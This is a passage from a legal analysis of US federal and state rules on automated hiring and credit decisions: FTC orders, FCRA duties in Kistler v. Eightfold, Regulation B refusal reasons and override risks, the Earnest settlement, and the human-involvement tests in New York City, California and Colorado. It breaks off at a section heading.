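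The FTC's *Decision* of March 2024 replaced a data security order that had bound Rite Aid since 2010 with these terms. They apply only to Rite Aid and the businesses it controls. A supermarket that never mentions automation bias to its guards breaks no rule by that alone, and the FTC would have to prove all three parts of the unfairness test to act against it. Rite Aid risked civil penalties simply for breaking the order, although this hardly matters now, since it closed its last stores in October 2025. Other companies can still use the order as a guide to the safeguards the FTC considered reasonable at the time.

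### FTC policy in 2025 and 2026

The FTC under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been more reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tools could generate consumer reviews. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving users the means to post false reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review its existing orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the first to result from that review.

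The FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025).

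A vendor that merely sells a scoring tool without an approval step is therefore an unlikely target. A case like Rite Aid could still meet the stricter standard, because the FTC had complaints from shoppers and the company's own records of false matches. A false claim of human review would be even easier to prosecute, since it resembles the deceptive claims about AI that the agency has pursued for years. In January 2025, for example, the FTC issued an order against DoNotPay over claims about what its "robot lawyer" could do.

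The FTC proposed its main new document on AI, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in July after a 2–0 vote, and the comment period closed at the end of that month. The proposal argues that AI companies have led customers to expect outputs as accurate and objective as the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers outputs towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that this theory generally excludes hallucinations, the errors that models make because of technical limits, and that a company can reduce its risk with a prominent disclosure. The proposal also criticises Colorado's AI law and suggests that federal law may displace such statutes.

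This theory could affect a vendor that adjusts a scoring model to narrow the gap between groups while telling customers that the scores only predict performance. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* urges the FTC to abandon the statement. The centre, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the agency of treating any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy.

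Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on the tool. If a model marks down women for career gaps that do not affect how well they work, removing the penalty makes it more accurate. If the vendor instead adds points to reach a target ratio, the scores may predict performance less well, and customers who bought them to predict performance have a better claim that the vendor misled them. The FTC's theory is stronger in the second case, which may also involve disparate treatment.

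None of this requires companies to have a person review decisions, or gives a defence to those that do. Even a final version would only be guidance, normally of the least binding kind, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

### When a score counts as a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people more specific rights than section 5 does. It regulates "consumer reports", and a score can count as one.

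Two conditions matter most. First, the information must bear on something like a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or personal characteristics, and someone must use it, or expect to use it, to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other benefits. Second, it must come from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, usually for a fee, to supply such reports to others. A background-check company fits this definition, but an employer that scores its own applicants with its own software does not, because no outside agency supplies a report.

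If an employer uses a consumer report, the Act requires several steps:

| Stage | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before obtaining the report | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate document, get written permission, and certify to the agency that it will follow the Act |
| Before rejecting the applicant because of the report | Employer | Give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights |
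| After the rejection | Employer | Send an adverse action notice that names the agency, states that the agency did not make the decision, and explains the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
| If the applicant disputes the report | Agency | Investigate without charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete information that is wrong or that it cannot verify |

These duties apply even when a human approves the decision. It is enough that the report contributed in part, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* notes that it makes no difference whether a recruiter, a set of rules or a machine-learning model decided. A recruiter who reads the report, weighs the rest of the application and rejects the applicant partly because of the report must still send both notices.

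The Act relies on the applicant to find errors, which makes sense for facts because she knows better than any recruiter whether a listed conviction is hers. But the Act does not require the employer to reconsider, and it sets no fixed waiting period between the first notice and the rejection, so an agency may correct the report after the job has gone to someone else. The right to dispute is also less useful against predictions, because an applicant who can show that a report lists the wrong degree would struggle to show that a score of 3 out of 5 should have been a 4.

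Lenders that use consumer reports must also send adverse action notices, and credit law separately requires them to give reasons for a refusal.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether these rights extend to AI hiring scores. Job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026. The company sells software that ranks candidates, and its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. The non-profit law firm Towards Justice filed the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which also relies on California's law on investigative consumer reports and its unfair competition law.

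The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered data from online sources, including social media profiles, and used it to score each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that the software labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. If the scores and profiles are consumer reports, Eightfold and its customers had a duty to applicants to take most of the steps in the table. The claims include failures in certification, disclosure, authorisation, notice and dispute procedures, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026).

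Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use. The company says the software only analyses information that applicants provide.

Much therefore depends on where the data came from. If Eightfold's software scored only what applicants had submitted to that employer, it would resemble a rented calculator. If Eightfold added information collected elsewhere, its product would look much more like a background check. The plaintiffs have the better argument on the wording about personal characteristics, since "introvert" plainly describes one. It will be harder for them to prove that Eightfold itself assembles or evaluates the information and supplies the result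 to employers.

In October 2024 the CFPB published a circular that favoured the plaintiffs, warning employers that the FCRA can cover scores that outside companies' algorithms give workers. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

The case is now in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In October 2026, Mills still described it as a test of whether AI scoring tools trigger the Act's duties. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of financial loss, so a vendor with many applicants in its system could owe a large sum. If the plaintiffs win, employers that buy such scores will have to show applicants the report before rejecting them, even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

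## Credit decisions: stated reasons, reconsideration and human discretion

Federal credit law allows a lender to leave the whole loan decision to software. But the lender must be able to tell a refused applicant the actual reasons, which may include an employee's reasons if the employee took part in the decision.

### Who the law covers and when lenders must explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Lenders also may not discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance or because they have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The Act covers loans to businesses and individuals, and it applies to online lenders as well as banks.

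The CFPB writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and leads their enforcement at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Other regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervise smaller banks. The OCC's handbook booklet *Fair Lending* (2023) explains how its examiners should look for lending discrimination.

A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses an individual, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The duty to explain also applies, with some exceptions, when a lender closes a customer's account, but not when an applicant asks for one interest rate and accepts a higher one. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the applicant also has the right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to get a copy of the report and dispute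 errors in it.

### Why "the model scored you low" is not a reason

Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. It expressly bars a lender from telling an applicant only that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan from a lender whose model adds up points and refuses anyone below 200. She scores 150.

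| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants at or just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with credit limits | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Time since last missed payment | 35 | 58 | 23 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| Time with current employer | 50 | 46 | None |
| Total | 150 | 204 | |

If the lender told the applicant only that she had scored 150, she would have nothing to check or change. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons using the comparison in the table. Her largest shortfalls are in card balances and missed payments, so the notice should say that her balances are too high for her credit limits and that she missed a payment recently. She can then pay down her cards or check whether the missed payment was hers.

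The commentary also lets the lender compare her with all applicants, which could produce different reasons for the same refusal. The choice of method matters more in a machine-learning model, because the factors interact and the lender has to estimate how much each one lowered the score.

### What a reviewer needs to see

When software and people share the decision, the commentary specifies which reasons the lender must give. If the applicant fails the model's scoring and an employee merely confirms the result, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If she passes the scoring but an underwriter then refuses her, they must come from what the underwriter actually reviewed. Some lenders send applications with scores near the cut-off to an underwriter, and if the underwriter refuses one, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

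A reviewer who sees only "150: decline" therefore can't check the notice or write one. She needs to see the facts behind each factor and how that factor affected the score. She also needs a way to record her own reason, including one the software's designers did not anticipate. If an applicant passes the model but she refuses him because his stated income looks implausible, the notice must give that reason, even if he lost no points for income.

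ECOA does not require a lender to reconsider a refusal, even if the applicant proves that the missed payment behind it was not hers. Colorado's ADMT Act, however, will give some refused borrowers a right to human review from January 2027. Some lenders reconsider voluntarily. OCC examiners look at how a bank handled requests to reconsider score-based refusals and whether it treated different groups consistently.

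### The CFPB's two circulars on algorithmic refusals

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms, including machine learning. The CFPB repeated this warning about opaque models in the joint statement of April 2023.

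Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item when the true reason was missing. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what she bought and where, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and they remain on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

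Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit because the statute requires it, and under Regulation B a bare reference to a score is still not enough. Refused applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. A court could reach the same conclusion about opaque models without the circular, because it follows closely from the text of the law. It is now easier to dispute how much detail a lender must give about someone's shopping.

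### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

The CFPB went further on disparate impact by changing the regulation itself. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, meaning liability for disparate impact. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing that language. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

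The final rule, effective 21 July 2026 and under challenge in court, deletes the old wording and states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons.

Federal supervisors had changed their approach to disparate impact before the rule took effect. The OCC announced in a July bulletin, *Fair Lending* (2025), that it had told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. The CFPB reported to Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

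Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret statutes themselves rather than simply defer to an agency. ECOA's text helps the CFPB because it lacks wording about the effects of an action, which appears in statutes where the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability. Against the CFPB's reading, NCLC points to 50 years in which Congress, the courts and regulators consistently took the opposite view.

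### Why overrides are a fair-lending risk

If the CFPB's reading holds, ECOA cases will depend on whether there was disparate treatment, which human discretion makes more likely. The OCC explained why in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). If a lender decides by score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so the lender can approve one and refuse the other without treating them unequally. If employees can override the score, two applicants with the same score can get different answers, and the lender has to explain the difference.

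A *low-side override* approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses someone who scored above it. Some overrides follow a bank policy. Others are based on information the model lacks, such as a large deposit, or on what the OCC called "gut feeling". Unequal treatment can also begin before the model runs, for example if a loan officer helps one applicant document her income but not another.

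Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply to a bank that requires a credit score of at least 660. The two groups have identical scores, and loan officers may approve applicants who score just below the cut-off.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 660 or more, all approved | 600 | 600 |
| Scored 640–659 | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by override, from those scoring 640–659 | 30 | 12 |
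| Scored below 640, all refused | 300 | 300 |
| Total approved | 630 | 612 |

Without overrides, the bank would have approved 600 people from each group. With overrides, 30% of white applicants just below the cut-off get a loan, compared with 12% of Black applicants with the same scores. The gap is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bank could easily miss the problem by checking only its totals. Its overall approval rates are 63% for white applicants and 61.2% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold used in employment. The override rate as the OCC defined it, which counts everyone below the cut-off, is only 7.5% for white applicants and 3% for Black applicants. The bank has to compare applicants with similar scores to see how large the difference is.

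Examiners would next ask why the bank approved the 30 white applicants. If the files give large deposits as the reason, examiners would look among the 88 refused Black applicants for people with similar deposits and scores at least as good as the lowest score among those 30. Finding several would suggest disparate treatment. If there were none, the deposits might explain the gap. The preference for depositors could still have a disparate impact, but OCC examiners no longer pursue that question.

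The OCC's booklet treats an unexplained difference in treatment as a possible sign of intent, even without evidence that anyone at the bank was prejudiced or set out to discriminate. It tells examiners to be sceptical of "gut feeling" and to ask what specific fact about the applicant's creditworthiness produced it. Examiners also look for signs of loose discretion, such as a long list of override criteria with no weights, or frequent use of "other" as the recorded reason. The OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance in April 2026, but these instructions are in the 2023 booklet, from which it has removed only the references to disparate impact.

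The CFPB may now be less likely to pursue the bank in this example, because the evidence is a comparison between files and the agency says it wants direct evidence of intent. Refused applicants and state officials could still sue.

Lenders still have reason to allow overrides. A loan officer may know that a missed payment was a bank error, and a ban would prevent the officer from correcting for it. The OCC advised banks to set out who may override a score and when, to track overrides by reason, and to check how the resulting loans perform. It also objected when banks' override figures excluded applicants in a band around the cut-off, although judgment matters most in those cases.

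Regulation B lets lenders use age more freely in statistical models than in human judgments. A properly validated model may score an applicant's age, as long as it does not count being 62 or older against her. An underwriter relying on judgment may generally consider age only to assess another aspect of creditworthiness, such as the significance of a short employment history.

### The Earnest Operations settlement

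The Massachusetts attorney general alleged problems with both the model and the underwriters at Earnest Operations, an online lender that makes and refinances student loans. Her office announced a settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with her office sets out the terms and allegations. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of law, and no court ruled on them.

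Earnest's system generally had three stages. The first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", included fixed "knockout rules" that automatically rejected applicants. The third was a "risk score". The models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate.

The attorney general objected to two features of the automated process. Until September 2017, the refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at the college they had attended. This penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Until June 2023, a knockout rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest had assessed whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

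Human judgment caused further problems at Earnest. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, underwriters could override the model on approval and price until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them, and no established way to record exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

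A lender that trains software on its employees' past decisions can preserve their inconsistencies even after they can no longer override the software. People had chosen the variables and weights in Earnest's refinancing model without firm procedures for deciding whether each one would predict default. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions.

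Earnest's refusal notices had two problems that matter for any review screen. Employees who refused an applicant had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, but some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, so employees picked other reasons. Later, Earnest used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee, who had to guess why the model had refused the applicant because she couldn't see how it had done so.

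Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to introduce controls on both its software and its staff:

- *Models and knockout rules.* It must test them for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update, keep an inventory of them, and appoint an internal oversight team.
- *Underwriters.* If it uses human judgment on creditworthiness, it must train those employees in fair lending, review their decisions annually and control their overrides. It must keep a record of each decision for at least four years.
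- *Refusal notices.* It must use interpretable models and be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice.
- *Banned practices.* It may not use college default rates or school rankings in its models, or automatically reject applicants for lacking a green card.

After an initial compliance report, the company must also report to the attorney general every year for three years. The settlement does not require a person to approve any loan or refusal.

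The claim about college default rates relies on disparate impact, which the CFPB has since rejected under ECOA, although the attorney general also relied on Massachusetts consumer-protection law. The CFPB has left in place the duty that supports the claim about inaccurate reasons.

### What the 2026 model-risk guidance covers

Banking regulators also oversee lending models to keep banks financially safe. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, which dated mainly from 2011. According to the OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models, who is responsible for them, and how banks should check products bought from vendors. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

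The guidance leaves out much that matters in automated lending. A "model" must apply statistical, economic or financial theories, so the definition excludes fixed rules with no such basis. It would not cover a bank's rule automatically refusing everyone without a green card, as Earnest allegedly did. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It does not apply to non-bank lenders.

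The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC says that it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that poor risk management can still bring criticism if it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. Sullivan & Cromwell adds that the excluded AI tools remain subject to the general standards for risk management at banks. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list no such request up to 2 December.

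On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. It advises examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more direct human oversight". A system's technical sophistication matters less than what it is authorized to do, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. The framework is for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner may therefore ask a bank why nobody reviews its AI system's refusals, but the framework does not require the bank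 to add a reviewer.

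## How much human involvement takes a tool outside a state law

Federal discrimination and credit law applies whether software or a person made the decision. State and local laws on automated decisions usually apply only if the software played a large enough part, so a company can take a tool outside them by leaving enough of the decision to a person. The amount of human involvement required varies widely. Under the weakest tests, an employee clicking to approve the software's output may be enough, while in Colorado an employer may have to prove that its recruiter based her decision on evidence other than that output.

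### "Solely automated" decisions

The oldest test covers only decisions that software makes alone. It comes from European data protection law, which has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" since 2018. Connecticut, Delaware and New Hampshire put similar wording into their general privacy statutes. These let people opt out of profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about them) when it contributes to a "solely automated" decision with serious effects, such as a refusal of housing.

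The word "solely" makes this test easy to escape. If a landlord's software rejects 400 prospective tenants and an employee presses "confirm" on the whole list, the landlord can argue that a person took part in every rejection.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2023) deal with this problem by distinguishing three levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the person does | Can the individual opt out? |
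|---|---|---|
| Solely automated processing | Nothing: no one reviews, oversees or intervenes | Yes |
| Human reviewed automated processing | Reviews the processing, but without meaningful consideration or without power over the outcome | Yes |
| Human involved automated processing | Meaningfully considers the data or the output, and has authority to change or influence the outcome | The company may refuse, but must explain the profiling and the person's role in it |

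The employee confirmed the 400 rejections without considering any of them, so the landlord's screening is at the middle level and the applicants can still opt out. The landlord could refuse their opt-out requests only if someone looked at each applicant's data or score and could reverse the result. The rules do not specify how long that person must spend or what they must read.

These privacy laws have little effect on jobs and loans, because they generally exclude job applicants and employees and exempt many financial institutions. Connecticut has also dropped the word "solely" from its test, so since July 2026 its opt-out has applied to "any automated decision" with such effects.

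### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers hiring tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers may not use such an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

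"Substantially assist" could describe almost any score that a recruiter finds useful. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limited the phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

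An employer can therefore give a score considerable influence without being covered by the law. If the score counts for 30% of the result and an interview and a work sample count for 35% each, the score carries less weight than either of the others, even though it will settle many close cases. Employers that use no formal weights have to judge for themselves how much their recruiters rely on the score.

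Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer without an audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters' discretion took the tool outside the definition.

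The city's regulator has done little to find out. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the regulator had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's 311 helpline, staff misdirected three quarters of them. The regulator had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

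The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no obvious way to learn that a tool scored her or how much weight the employer gave the score.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulation defines ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, human involvement has three parts, and a reviewer has to meet all of them:

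1. *Understanding.* She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. A recruiter who does not know whether a score of 70 measures experience, predicted performance or similarity to past hires would probably fail this part.
2. *Analysis.* She must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. A recruiter who sees the score but never opens the CV would fail.
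3. *Authority.* She must be able to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to advance a low-scoring applicant might fail, unless the director does the analysis instead.

California's test is stricter than Colorado's 2023 privacy rules, which let a person consider either the data or the output and did not expressly require them to know how to interpret the output. But the California regulation does not set a minimum time for the analysis or require reviewers to disagree with the tool at any particular rate, so a recruiter who reads every CV and always agrees with the score can still satisfy all three parts of the test.

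If she does, the tool is not ADMT, and these rules do not require the business to notify applicants about it, explain it or offer an opt-out. The tool may still be covered by California's employment discrimination regulations, which also apply to software that facilitates a human decision.

Even simple technology can meet the definition. According to National Law Review, the definition includes rule-based credit scoring if no person carries out a real review, and it can include a spreadsheet that replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet analysis to decide whom to promote, which the final text omits while keeping the principle.

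### The "key factor" draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a much broader definition. Its November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person used its output as a "key factor" in a decision. The draft gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. The rules would have covered such a tool even if the reviewer was careful and well trained.

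The agency dropped this language in May 2025, after businesses complained that the draft was too broad and too expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the agency to narrow its proposals, and board member Alastair Mactaggart had argued that they reached far beyond privacy. The California news organisation CalMatters reported that month that staff expected the revisions to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. Staff also expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to become exempt. These estimates include the effects of other changes, such as removing behavioural advertising from the ADMT rules, so they do not show how much the narrower definition alone would save.

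Labour and privacy groups opposed the change because employers commonly use these tools to advise people who make the final decision. The "key factor" test would have given job applicants in these cases a notice and other rights. Under the final test, they have these rights only if the human review is inadequate, and the business first decides whether its own review is adequate.

The narrower test gives businesses a reason to improve human review. A company that wants to avoid the ADMT rules has to train its reviewers, show them the rest of the file and let them disagree with the tool. Under the "key factor" draft, it could have done all this and still had the same duties as a company whose reviewers approved the tool's outputs without checking them.

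### Colorado's statutory test

Colorado's ADMT Act, by contrast, applies to technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, so a tool can qualify without replacing a human decision-maker. The main limit is that the output must "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the output must be more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome. The bill lists ranking, scoring, recommending and narrowing the options as ways to affect it. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

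The act replaced Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect. That law would have covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one.

The 2026 act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The exclusion may be hard to apply to software that summarises CVs. A summary that lists six years of bookkeeping and a diploma only presents information, but if it adds that the applicant "seems a weak fit", it also contains a judgment about her. In its August 2026 proposal, the attorney general's office treated any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference that could influence a decision.

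CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and asked for rules to tighten it. Colorado's legislature had allowed the attorney general to clarify the test with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

### Two ways to read "de minimis"

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a minimal factor. Under Standard 1, a factor was minimal only if its effect on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it did not become minimal just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was minimal if it was not substantial, which could be the case when independent information "played a significantly larger role".

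The two standards can give different answers even when a score changes the result. Suppose an employer hires applicants with a weighted total of at least 70:

| Criterion | Weight | Applicant's mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 60% | 70 | 42 |
| Work sample | 30% | 70 | 21 |
| Software's match score | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Total | | | 65 |

With a match score of 70, she would have had a total of 70 and got the job. The software therefore had more than a trivial effect on the outcome, so Standard 1 would cover the tool. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the score was a minimal factor because the interview and work sample counted for nine times as much.

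Lenders preferred Standard 2. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer finance companies, argued that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even when independent factors determined the result. The attorney general's October draft adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the choice.

Standard 2 is a reasonable reading of "de minimis" if the tool's influence is small in every case. It fits less well when, as in the table, an applicant lost the job because of the score.

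### The presumption and how to rebut it

Under the rules the attorney general adopted in November, an employer that looked at a tool's score must prove that the score did not materially influence its decision. Staney, who writes about recruitment, quotes Rule 6.2, which presumes material influence if the tool produces an output about a person, such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation, and the deployer (the organisation using the tool, here the employer) reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

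The employment law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that a similar presumption in the August draft fitted most applicant-screening and résumé-ranking software. In its later analysis of the adopted rules, which Staney also quotes, the firm warns employers that saying "a human made the final call" does not by itself rebut the presumption.

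Evidence that can rebut it includes:

- *Independent review.* The person deciding reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- *Time.* She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- *Authority.* She could conduct her own review and decide on the strength of it.
- *Expertise.* She understood the subject well enough to assess the information.
- *Disagreement.* The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

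The first, third and fourth items come from Standard 2, while disagreement appeared in August only under Standard 1. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also recognised hard cut-offs that an employer applies consistently. For example, if a hospital rejects every nurse without a licence, it can show that an unlicensed applicant's low match score made no difference.

In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption that the score had a material influence still applies, because the manager saw the score during the decision. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if the manager can supply evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it.

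Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were not yet final. They are due to take effect on the same day as the act. A court order in a suit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge decides.

### One recruiter under both states' tests

Suppose a large retailer hires in both states and receives 200 applications for a bookkeeping job. Its software gives one applicant, Daniel, a match score of 41 out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, reads his CV, interviews him for half an hour and rejects him because he could not explain how to reconcile two accounts.

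In California, the software is probably not ADMT for this decision. The recruiter analysed the score along with the CV and the interview, and she had authority to hire Daniel despite the score. The retailer also has to be able to say that she knew what the score meant.

In Colorado, the presumption applies against the retailer because she saw the score before deciding. The retailer will probably rebut it if her interview notes record the failed question, since that is good evidence of an independent reason for the rejection. Even if she did the same work, the retailer may not be able to rebut the presumption if she kept no notes.

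Small changes in the facts can alter the answer:

| What happened | California's privacy rules | Colorado's ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter rejected Daniel on the score alone | Apply | Applies |
| She read the CV and interviewed him, and understood the score | Probably do not apply | Presumed to apply; the retailer can probably rebut this with evidence of the review |
| She did the same but did not know what the score measured | Probably apply if she relied on the score | Presumed to apply; the retailer may still rebut this if the CV and interview decided the matter |
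| She recorded her decision before seeing the score | Probably do not apply | The presumption does not arise |
| She interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, and Daniel was not among them | Apply to his rejection | Applies to his rejection |

As the third row shows, a reviewer in California has to understand and analyse the output, while in Colorado the employer has to show that she reached her decision independently of it. To show this, her expertise in bookkeeping matters more than her knowledge of the software. Hiding the score until she has recorded a decision is therefore a simple way to avoid Colorado's presumption, but she then makes at least her first decision without any useful information the score contains.

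The last row would describe 180 of the 200 applicants. The recruiter's assessment of the 20 interviewees, however careful, is not human involvement in rejecting the other 180.

If the recruiter gave the score the same weight as the interview, the tool would fall outside New York City's Local Law 144, because the score would not outweigh every other criterion. California's rules would not apply either if she met the three-part test, but Colorado's act probably would apply. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, used an equally weighted score as an example of what an employer must disclose to a rejected applicant. In another example, the employer had to send the disclosure even though two people had reviewed the software's recommendation against promoting an employee.

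### The dispute over the presumption

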